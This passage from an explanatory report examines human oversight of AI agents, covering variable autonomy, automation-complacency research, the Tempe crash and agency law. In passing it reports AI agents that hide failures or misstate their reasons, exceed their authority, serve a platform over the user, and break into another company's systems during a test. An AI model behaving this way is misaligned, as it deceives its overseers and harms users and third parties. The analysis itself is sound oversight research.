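This kind of control also does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, because the weapon serves the commander's reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter view, on which a system must respond to the reasons that justify an action, not just those that motivate its principal. This view offers third parties more protection, but people would have to agree on which reasons are good before they could agree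 on whether a machine is under control.

### Freeing people for larger decisions

Automation might also increase what people are able to do. Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, looked for this effect in three case studies of systems that help people make decisions:

- **Air traffic management:** interviews and a workshop with four representatives of a research project.
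- **Crisis management:** interviews with six representatives of the developers and six users, and a workshop with the developers' representatives.
- **Crowd evacuation:** two focus groups with a total of eight project representatives.

In air traffic control, a choice that suits one operator can force a worse choice on operators later in the sequence. The researchers wanted software to handle scheduling details so that operators could plan further ahead and across locations. One researcher described introducing automation gradually "in the smaller decisions" so people could concentrate on larger ones. In the evacuation project, participants expected software to detect unplanned movements in a crowd so that staff could guide people to safety.

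The crisis managers already had a great deal of freedom because they configured their system themselves, but many lacked the technical knowledge to do it well. So less automation did not give them more effective control. They wanted the system to find the relevant plans and checklists for them, as long as they could stop it and improvise.

This is weak evidence that automation delivers the benefits people hope for. Only six of the 24 participants were interviewed as users, and most of the evidence is what project staff expected to happen. Nobody measured whether controllers who made fewer small decisions made better large ones, or whether they could still make the small ones if the software failed.

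Følstad and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a few cases, all of them about decision support. There, software mostly informs a person who then decides, whereas an AI agent acts. Følstad and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that automating the collection and analysis of information usually improves routine performance without making people worse at coping with failures. That finding doesn't cover automation that also chooses and carries out actions.

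### Changing the level during the work

The right amount of autonomy may change during a task. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, therefore propose *variable autonomy*, in which a system can move between full human control and full autonomy while it operates. A person can also take over one part of the system and leave the rest alone. Designers have to settle several questions:

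- **What can change?** They might vary the agent's permissions, the number of tasks it handles or its access to information.
- **Who can change it?** They might reserve this power for people or let the agent change the level too.
- **When and why?** The change might come before an expected problem or after an error, and designers must decide what triggers it.

For example, the shop owner could let the coding agent work freely on a test copy of her website but make it ask before accessing customer records. If a test failed, the agent could lower its own autonomy, but only she could raise it again. Methnani and colleagues would sometimes let the system start a transfer of control when a person is unresponsive or under extreme stress. That might prevent an accident, but it makes the person's control depend on how well the system judges their condition.

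Their main example is the Apple Card, a credit card whose lending system came from Goldman Sachs. Customers complained that the system gave men much higher credit limits than their wives, and staff could tell them only that an algorithm had decided. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy would have required someone who could examine a disputed decision and take it over. Such a person would probably have helped, but an ordinary appeals office with access to the records could have done the same. The case is a good argument for letting people step in, but it doesn't test whether variable autonomy works.

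Methnani and colleagues also warn that people may not be ready when a system hands control back to them. In a high-risk situation, a design that assumes they are ready can cause the failure it was supposed to prevent.

### Autonomy as a choice

Variable autonomy is possible only if people can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, as Feng and colleagues argue they can. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, engineers at ExxonMobil turn the idea into a procedure for organisations that deploy agents:

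1. Assess what the agent can do. This sets the highest level of autonomy that anyone could sensibly allow it.
2. Ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable.
3. If it isn't, move down a level and ask again.
4. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, redesign the system.

Companies already require some employees to get a manager's approval for work they are fully able to do. ExxonMobil engineers describe a similar limit on a working data-engineering agent, which is capable of more autonomy than the company chooses to allow.

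Holding back a capable agent, however, doesn't show that autonomy and control can increase together. The ExxonMobil engineers accept that at higher levels of autonomy, human control becomes less direct and actions become harder to reverse. Their procedure manages this trade-off, which Shneiderman hopes to avoid.

The range of tools an agent can use is another separate setting. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. It needs little supervision because it can't alter any official record. The paper argues, however, that designers should choose the two settings together, giving an agent less power to do damage when fewer people are there to catch its errors. People can then give up control over an agent's individual steps and still keep firm limits on what can happen.

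### The difficulty of measuring control

It is hard to test whether a design has raised both autonomy and control. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of each. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise finds no standard way to measure autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes a pilot method that rates agents' autonomy by inspecting their code. But even a reliable autonomy rating wouldn't show how well a person could redirect the agent.

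Tracking is especially hard to measure because it concerns what a system would do in other situations. Testers can show the classifier a husky in the snow once they think of that case, but they can't list every situation an agent with an open-ended task might face.

They also have to decide which reasons to test. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a system can track immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. The coding agent might prevent clashes by cancelling the later of any two bookings, even if the customer who made it had failing brakes. The agent would have done what the owner asked but failed to track her more distant reason for running the shop, which is to repair cars like that one.

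Kozlovski adds that reasons do not always favour one action. Suppose one repair would make a website faster, another would make it easier to maintain, and neither is better overall. The owner's reasons then don't determine which repair the agent should choose. The agent could ask her, but frequent questions would reduce the benefit of delegating.

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues describe a way to score the tracing condition. Evaluators rate each person on a six-point scale for operational control, involvement, understanding of the system and awareness of their moral responsibility. They take the best score anyone gets on each aspect and use the lowest of those four as the final score. This method could miss the gap between the shop owner and the engineers. If the engineers get top marks for understanding and the owner gets top marks for responsibility, the arrangement can score well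 even though nobody has both. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues concede that notions such as responsibility "are not meant to be quantified".

The two conditions can still help people find faults, such as an agent that nobody responsible for it understands. A company would find it much harder to use them to prove that its agent is under control.

### What competition rewards

Even if designers can combine high autonomy with high control, employers may not want to pay for it. One participant in the evacuation project that Følstad and colleagues studied said that an owner who wanted to cut costs might have each employee monitor five times as many cameras. The same software could give staff more time to think, or it could leave fewer staff with more to watch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note a similar pressure in war, where the advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement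 armies require.

Companies that use coding agents now face this pressure. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent by default asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without these interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business users who adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users may have differed from others in other ways, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software. Still, a figure like this gives a company and its competitors a reason to leave their agents unattended.

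Users may have lost less control through the change than it seems. Anthropic says users had been approving 97% of requests, and that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

People who stop approving each of an agent's steps may still step in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone more, but also interrupted it more often. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports from the same research that new users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. However, the number of interruptions doesn't show how many problems people missed, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

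Public agencies, like businesses, face pressure to remove human checks. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes a public-sector project whose designers considered having an expert confirm where each incoming document should go before an agent emailed it there. As the system became more accurate, they left this check out of the working version and sent only uncertain cases to an expert.

Some organisations have good reasons to keep more control. The ExxonMobil engineers distinguish a coding agent whose changes people can reverse from an agent that controls an industrial chemical process, whose effects they can't. A company that would bear the cost of an accident has a reason to pay for human control. That incentive is much weaker if the company gets the extra output and others suffer from the agent's mistakes.

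## The case that human supervisors cannot do the job they are given

Some people argue that a person "in the loop", who is supposed to watch, approve or correct what a machine does, often lacks the means to control it. They think working with the machine wears away the attention and skill the job needs, so even conscientious supervisors would eventually fail.

### What automation leaves for people

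The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operators are left with the rest, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has spent years watching the controller may handle the plant like a novice. Yet operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

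Supervisors also need to know what the plant is doing when they have to act. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act within seconds has no time to do that.

Supervisors also struggle to keep watching a system. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

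Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to supervise a computer that decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. Nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so the supervisor can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the supervisor's judgement when the two disagree.

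In Aghion and Tirole's model, the owner of the repair shop checks less because checking is no longer worth her time. According to Bainbridge's argument, the owner would also get worse at checking. Bainbridge suspected that the problem would grow, because the supervisors of her day still relied on what they had learned from running their plants by hand, and their successors would never have had that experience.

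### Experiments on people out of the loop

Psychologists have tested parts of this argument in the laboratory. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist. They measured people's situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. After the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low awareness. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from working through the problem to passively taking in the system's output.

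*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compared ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times for a minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked the students what was going on.

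The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer carried out their decisions but left the strategy and the choices to them. They did less well when it also helped devise strategies, and they missed the most boxes when they did everything by hand.

The meta-analysis that Følstad and colleagues cite combined 18 experiments of this kind. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much they automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched people's performance. A score of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse.

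| | All experiments with data | Experiments that compared automating information with automating choices |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation generally helped people while it worked and hurt them when it failed. The harm was greatest when a system went from gathering and analysing information to choosing what to do. The researchers attribute this to people losing awareness of the situation when they no longer choose the actions themselves.

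This matters for AI agents because choosing what to do is most of what makes them agents. A program that flags suspicious bookings leaves each decision to the shop owner, whereas an agent that cancels them makes the decision itself. But the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments behind that column seem to have measured what happened after a breakdown, and in 15 of the full set of 18 experiments the participants were students or other novices.

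### Supervising an AI agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this research to AI agents and summarise their conclusion as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the design of current agents makes supervision difficult from the start, and that long use then makes people worse at supervising.

Supervising an agent is hard partly because the user has two jobs. A shop owner who wants her website fixed is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. If her coding agent asks to change a database, she has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee what the change might break. The information she needs may be scattered through long records of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and messages to other programs, and some of it may be gone by the time she looks. Agents can also misstate why they acted or write reports that hide a failure.

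Human supervisors tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when these are wrong, and they agree more readily with a recommendation if they see it before forming an opinion. After many requests for approval, they stop paying close attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi complain that developers build agents to display their own processing, when they should start from what a supervisor needs to understand that processing.

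People who hand work to agents get less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and spotting mistakes. Beginners may never learn the skills they would need to catch an agent's errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, developers may end up training agents to produce that kind of work, which would make the next generation of agents harder to supervise.

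Only some of the evidence for these claims comes from studies of agents.

| Claim | Main evidence | Technology studied |
|---|---|---|
| Users take shortcuts when they check an agent's work | Interviews with developers, and developers' own accounts | AI agents |
| Supervisors lose track of what is happening and take over badly | Laboratory experiments, mostly from the 1990s | Older automation |
| Skills fade with long use | An observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and older research on operators | Other AI tools and older automation |
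| People think less critically | Reviews of students' use of AI, and brain recordings of people writing essays | Mostly chatbots |
| Poor supervision makes later agents harder to supervise | Studies of flattering chatbots and of agents that conceal failures, but no direct test of the loop | A prediction about agents |

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They interviewed 17 developers, mostly very experienced programmers, in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into setting limits, agreeing a plan with the agent beforehand and reviewing the code afterwards.

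Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a change as small as a font size. To save effort, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had actually done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
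- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut is the most worrying because it means people check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after deciding that every line "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues do not regard these shortcuts as laziness, since nobody could review everything an agent produces. Some developers were much stricter than others, and one read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The study shows that supervision is patchy, but it can't show that using agents made these developers worse at it, because the researchers interviewed each developer only once. The central claim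 of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore still depends mainly on research about other technology.

### Designing the job around the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi do not conclude that people should give up on supervision. They propose six groups of supports, some for developers to build into agents and others for employers to organise:

- Slow people down at important moments. A supervisor might write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
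- Ask for fewer decisions. An agent could finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, after software has checked whatever needs no judgement.
- Measure the supervision. Employers could look for reviews that keep getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them.
- Train people, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.
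- Limit fatigue with breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts on long jobs.
- Choose supervisors who know the subject and don't benefit from approving the output, and drop targets that punish them for taking their time.

Several possible remedies come from settings where supervision is a profession. Airport security services, for example, insert images of fake threats into X-rays of luggage to test their screeners. Bainbridge had warned against a similar practice, artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because she thought it would make operators distrust the computer. Employers might avoid this by telling supervisors afterwards which errors were planted, but experiments are needed to find out whether that works for AI agents.

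The supports have other drawbacks. Measuring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge, and an employer could reuse the data to judge people's performance. There is also early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Most of the organisational measures need more than one person, so the shop owner can't rotate with a colleague or appoint an independent reviewer if she is the only one supervising her agent.

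Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real and gives a reason to expect adaptation to be harder. But their evidence that people aren't adapting consists largely of personal accounts and the essay-writing study, and neither can show how people will supervise agents after several years of experience.

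### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

Supervisors who can't do the job may still be blamed when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

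The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a good test of the idea. Uber's car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with a test driver behind the wheel, when Herzberg began to cross the road at night, pushing a bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

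| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The driver looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. It never correctly predicted her path. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent. Its design ruled out emergency braking just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, so it relied on the driver. |
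| About 1 second | The driver looked up. |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. |

A driver who relied on the system to reveal the danger would have had almost no time to act. But this driver could have taken control at any point, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact if she had been watching the road. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she first told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface. Her phone records later showed that she had been streaming a television show.

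Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely checked the footage. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

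The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing of the road as contributing factors. It also described the driver's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little to prevent such complacency.

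Only the driver faced criminal charges. Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea fits this outcome better than the driver's conduct. The driver had more control than the term suggests, and 19 minutes is less than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, so fading attention doesn't explain why she was watching television. But Uber had given her a monotonous job to do alone, removed the safeguards around her and seldom checked her work. Blaming her alone would leave the next driver in the same position. Uber's changes after the crash support this reading. It put a second person back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's safety systems on. It also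 told investigators that its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### When supervisors do well

Supervisors don't always fail. Bainbridge herself thought that people who are not under time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". She described research in which people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. In another study, pilots dealing with an emergency said they planned more when the autopilot was on. Bainbridge reported a suggestion that the autopilot freed them to think about other things.

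Critics also doubt that laboratory results carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should draw design principles from evidence about complex systems instead of trying to predict performance in them from experiments. This is a fair criticism of conclusions drawn from experiments in which students clear boxes off a screen, but it doesn't show that professionals do better. Three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and their results followed the same general pattern, although three is too few to settle the matter. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers who supervise partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies reporting that drivers' mental workload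 was much the same as in ordinary driving.

Bainbridge's paper is more useful on when supervision can work, which depends mainly on time. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what is wrong, they can reasonably be expected to take over. If the process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide that response and failure would be unacceptable. By this standard, the shop owner can supervise a coding agent that works on a test copy of her website, because nothing reaches her customers until she has looked at it, but she can't supervise an agent that makes irreversible payments faster than she can read about them.

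Failures also have to be easy to see. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot didn't notice it. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An agent that works around an error without reporting it, or reports success when it has failed, puts its supervisor in much the same position.

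Finally, supervisors need regular practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. A software company could have its developers write some of their own code. This wouldn't help the shop owner, who has no programming skill to maintain. Practice is also expensive, and Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. A company with a very reliable agent would have to pay people to practise work that the agent nearly always does well.

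## The case for treating AI agents like human agents in law and ethics

Few employers watch everything their staff do, and many couldn't do the work themselves. They delegate anyway, partly because they know in advance from old legal rules which of an employee's promises they must keep and which mistakes they must pay for. Some lawyers and philosophers think AI agents should be treated similarly. On this view, anyone who gets help loses sight of some of the steps, and what matters is that somebody answers for the result. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found two main ways of describing such systems, either as systems that pursue goals by themselves or as agents that act for a particular principal.

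### How agency law works

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, as a buyer does for a company. In American law, the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), by a computer scientist and a legal scholar, compares the rules of agency law with the way developers train AI agents.

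An agent's *actual authority* covers what the principal asked for and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose the principal wants a document delivered by 10 the next morning for no more than $100. An agent who chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable lately has probably stayed within that authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and may have to pay the extra $50.

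*Apparent authority* depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. If a company gives someone the title of vice-president and matching business cards, it may have to honour a large contract that this person had no permission to sign. The principal bears the risk because the principal can manage those appearances.

The agent also owes the principal loyalty. An agent who has $10,000 to buy some goods and finds them for $9,000 can't keep the difference. No principal could list every way an agent might take advantage, so the duty also covers unlisted ones.

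The law also gives outsiders some protection. If an authorised agent says whom they act for, the contract is between the outsider and the principal, and the outsider can check whether the principal can pay. The outsider can sue the agent if the agent hid the principal or lacked the authority to make the deal. Riedl and Desai argue that without such rules, principals could keep good deals and disown bad ones, and hardly anyone would trade with an agent.

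Injuries come under another rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). An employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee carefully. If a mechanic carelessly hits a cyclist while testing a customer's brakes, the owner of the repair shop pays. The owner probably doesn't pay if the mechanic had borrowed the car to visit a friend, and usually doesn't if the person at fault was an independent contractor who decided how to do the work.

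### Applying the rules to software

Suppose the owner tells an AI agent to restock brake parts for no more than £1,000, and it orders £1,400 worth. She gave the agent the shop's purchasing account, and the supplier has filled orders from that account for years. If a court applied the rule on apparent authority, she would probably have to pay. That seems fair, because she could have set a limit on the account, while the supplier could not have known what she had told the agent.

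A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that bereavement discounts could be claimed after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation, but for negligent misrepresentation rather than under agency law.

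Several of the rules, however, depend on an agent whom somebody can sue or punish.

| Rule | With a human agent | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | An agent who overspends may have to repay the excess. | The agent has no money of its own. |
| Loyalty | The agent must give up secret profits. | The profits may go to the company that runs the agent. |
| Disclosure | An outsider can sue an agent who hid the principal. | The outsider has to trace the user or the developer. |
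| Employer's liability | The employer pays if the employee acted wrongfully. | A court has to decide what counts as wrongful conduct by a program. |

Someone else therefore has to bear losses that a human agent might have borne. Riedl and Desai consider it an open question whether the companies that trained or deployed the agent could have to bear them.

The legal scholar Anat Lior proposed in 2020 that courts extend the employer's rule to AI by analogy. Courts would have to decide whether an AI agent is more like an employee or a contractor, which they usually do by asking how much the person paying can control how the work is done. An owner who leaves every step to her agent looks like someone hiring a contractor, so if courts applied this test mechanically, she could escape liability by giving up more control. Supporters of the analogy need to rule this out, perhaps by treating every AI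 agent as an employee for this purpose.

Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about AI agents that shop online. Sellers ask for a card before they accept an order, banks decline payments above the buyer's credit limit, and a buyer can often get a mistaken payment reversed. These checks work for purchases, but they don't help people whom an agent libels or injures.

They also thought it increasingly unlikely that a well-trained agent would respond to a harmless request with a plan that overtly hurt somebody. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 while taking a test, which makes that claim harder to believe about agents in general. The incident is weaker evidence about shopping agents, because the models involved were experimental and, according to California's lawyers, lacked protections that OpenAI builds into its public models.

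### Where the comparison is weakest

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt argues that this arrangement raises the same problems as delegating to a person: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, its authority is unclear, and it may not be loyal.

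Human agents usually know more about the job than their principals do, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, so agency law requires them to pass on what the principal would want to know. A principal who doubts an employee's account can question the employee and compare the answers with what colleagues remember. With an AI agent, the principal may get a summary of thousands of decisions that nobody can fully interpret.

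One shopping agent raised the question of authority when it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai point out that even an instruction to get the best price is hard to apply just after an outbreak of bird flu, when eggs are scarce. Some customers would pay almost any price, while others would go without. A human assistant might not know what the customer wanted either, but would probably call to ask before spending $31.

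Human agents also can't normally hand their job to someone else without the principal's consent. An AI agent may routinely divide a task among several other agents, and the user may not know they exist.

Loyalty is harder still. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that a user has asked to find a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer the same model, and the agent buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has told it to favour that seller. The user stayed within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human buyer who did this for a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty. Hidden instructions of this kind can take priority over the user's. Under OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, its models were to follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's and then the user's.

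A disloyal AI agent can still be under human control, though people often describe it as having escaped that control. The platform controls the phonograph agent well. The user's problem is that the agent works for both her and the platform, and she knows only that it works for her. Better oversight by the platform would make the agent serve her less.

Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act faster than people can follow and for reasons people can't interpret. A commission makes a salesperson try harder, and the threat of dismissal discourages theft, but neither has an obvious equivalent for software. Unlike employers, developers can change the agent itself. Riedl and Desai want them to train agents to be loyal to the user, within the law, and to tell outsiders whom they represent. This would help in the phonograph case only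 if the platform had a reason to want a loyal agent, which may require the threat of liability.

### Relying on someone else's action

Agency law begins with an agreement, and a program can't legally agree to anything. In *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone proposed a broader account of delegation, meant to cover both people and software. In their theory, a client delegates when they want something done and build another party's expected action into their own plan.

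Delegation can happen with or without an agreement. Suppose the pavement outside the repair shop is icy. The owner might leave it alone because the café next door always puts down grit. This is *weak* delegation, and the café's staff needn't know that she is relying on them. If she leaves a bag of grit by their door as a hint, she is influencing what they do, but they still haven't promised anything. The delegation is *strong* only when she asks and they accept.

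The theory helps explain why people can delegate to a machine that owes them nothing. They only need to expect it to act. But a user who relies on a program has no grounds for complaint against it if it fails, just as someone who relies on the café's customers without an agreement has none against a customer who fails to act as expected. The user has someone to complain to only if other people answer for the program.

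Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish delegated tasks by how open they are. In a *closed* delegation, the client specifies the action, such as ordering four sets of brake pads with a given part number from a given supplier. In an *open* one, the client gives only the goal, such as never running out of brake parts, and the contractor works out how to reach it. Most tasks fall somewhere between. The client may leave a task open because the contractor knows more or because nobody can predict the circumstances, so closing it might make the result worse.

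An open task can go wrong even when both sides want the same thing. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this a collaborative conflict. The contractor tries to help by doing more than was requested. An agent asked to order brake pads might notice the shop is also low on discs and buy those too. The owner might be grateful, or she might have been about to change supplier.

A contractor with more knowledge and better planning will see more such opportunities. Under agency law, the question would be whether the agent could reasonably have understood the discs to be part of the job, which is often hard to say. So an agent may go beyond its scope simply because it has a theory about what its principal would like, even if it isn't malfunctioning or pursuing a purpose of its own.

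### The responsibility gap

Lawyers can make someone pay for an accident without deciding that anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the moral question in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, so its makers and users can't predict or control what it does in a particular case.
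3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does in that case.
4. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) summarises a similar argument by Robert Sparrow about autonomous weapons. The programmers can't fully predict what the weapon will do, and the commander's orders don't fully determine it. Blaming the weapon is pointless because nobody can punish it. John Danaher adds that people who have lost someone usually want to see a culprit punished, but here they would find no suitable one.

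The argument is valid if the first two premises use "knowledge" and "control" in the same way, but it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry forest can't predict which trees will burn or control the fire once it spreads, but they are still to blame because they knew a forest fire was likely. If general knowledge of the danger is enough for responsibility, the second premise is true only if people lack even that knowledge, and they do have it about many learning machines.

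Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices and on the practices people set up around a technology. Even if engineers can't predict what a system will do, someone decides to release it, and others can hold that person responsible for the decision. The tracing condition for meaningful human control is based on the same reasoning.

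Nyholm questions whether the machine acts independently. He compares a self-driving car to a small child raking leaves on a parent's instructions. The child does most of the work, but the parent chose the task, watches, and can stop the child. If an adult brings a child along to rob a bank and the child holds the gun, we blame the adult. Nyholm likewise sees the car as the junior partner in a collaboration that people lead. To decide who is most responsible, he would ask who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it, and who broadly understands how it works.

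For a coding agent that loses the repair shop's bookings, these questions would point to different people. The owner chose the goal and can stop the agent. The developer understands the agent better and decides how it behaves. Perhaps neither was watching it. Nyholm accepts that dividing responsibility among several people can be very difficult and doesn't try to settle how to do it. His reply identifies people who could be responsible but leaves them to dispute which of them is, and this may not seem much better to someone who has lost money.

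Nyholm also describes supervisors who would step in if necessary. Research on automation by Bainbridge and her successors suggests that many would not notice in time. And an agent breaking into a stranger's computers is not following a goal anyone set for it. Nyholm concedes that real gaps could open if people completely lost control of a machine. Johnson's reply is stronger here because it concerns the decision to deploy, which comes before any loss of control.

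Zoë Porter's reply, in *Moral Responsibility for Unforeseen Harms Caused by Autonomous Systems*, is the closest to agency law. She uses delegation to trace responsibility from the proxy that acts to the principals who decided to use it, even though they later lacked knowledge and control. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether their purpose justified the risk. A hospital that uses a well-tested system to find tumours may be responsible for a missed one without having done anything wrong, while a company that takes a similar risk to save a little money on customer service might deserve blame.

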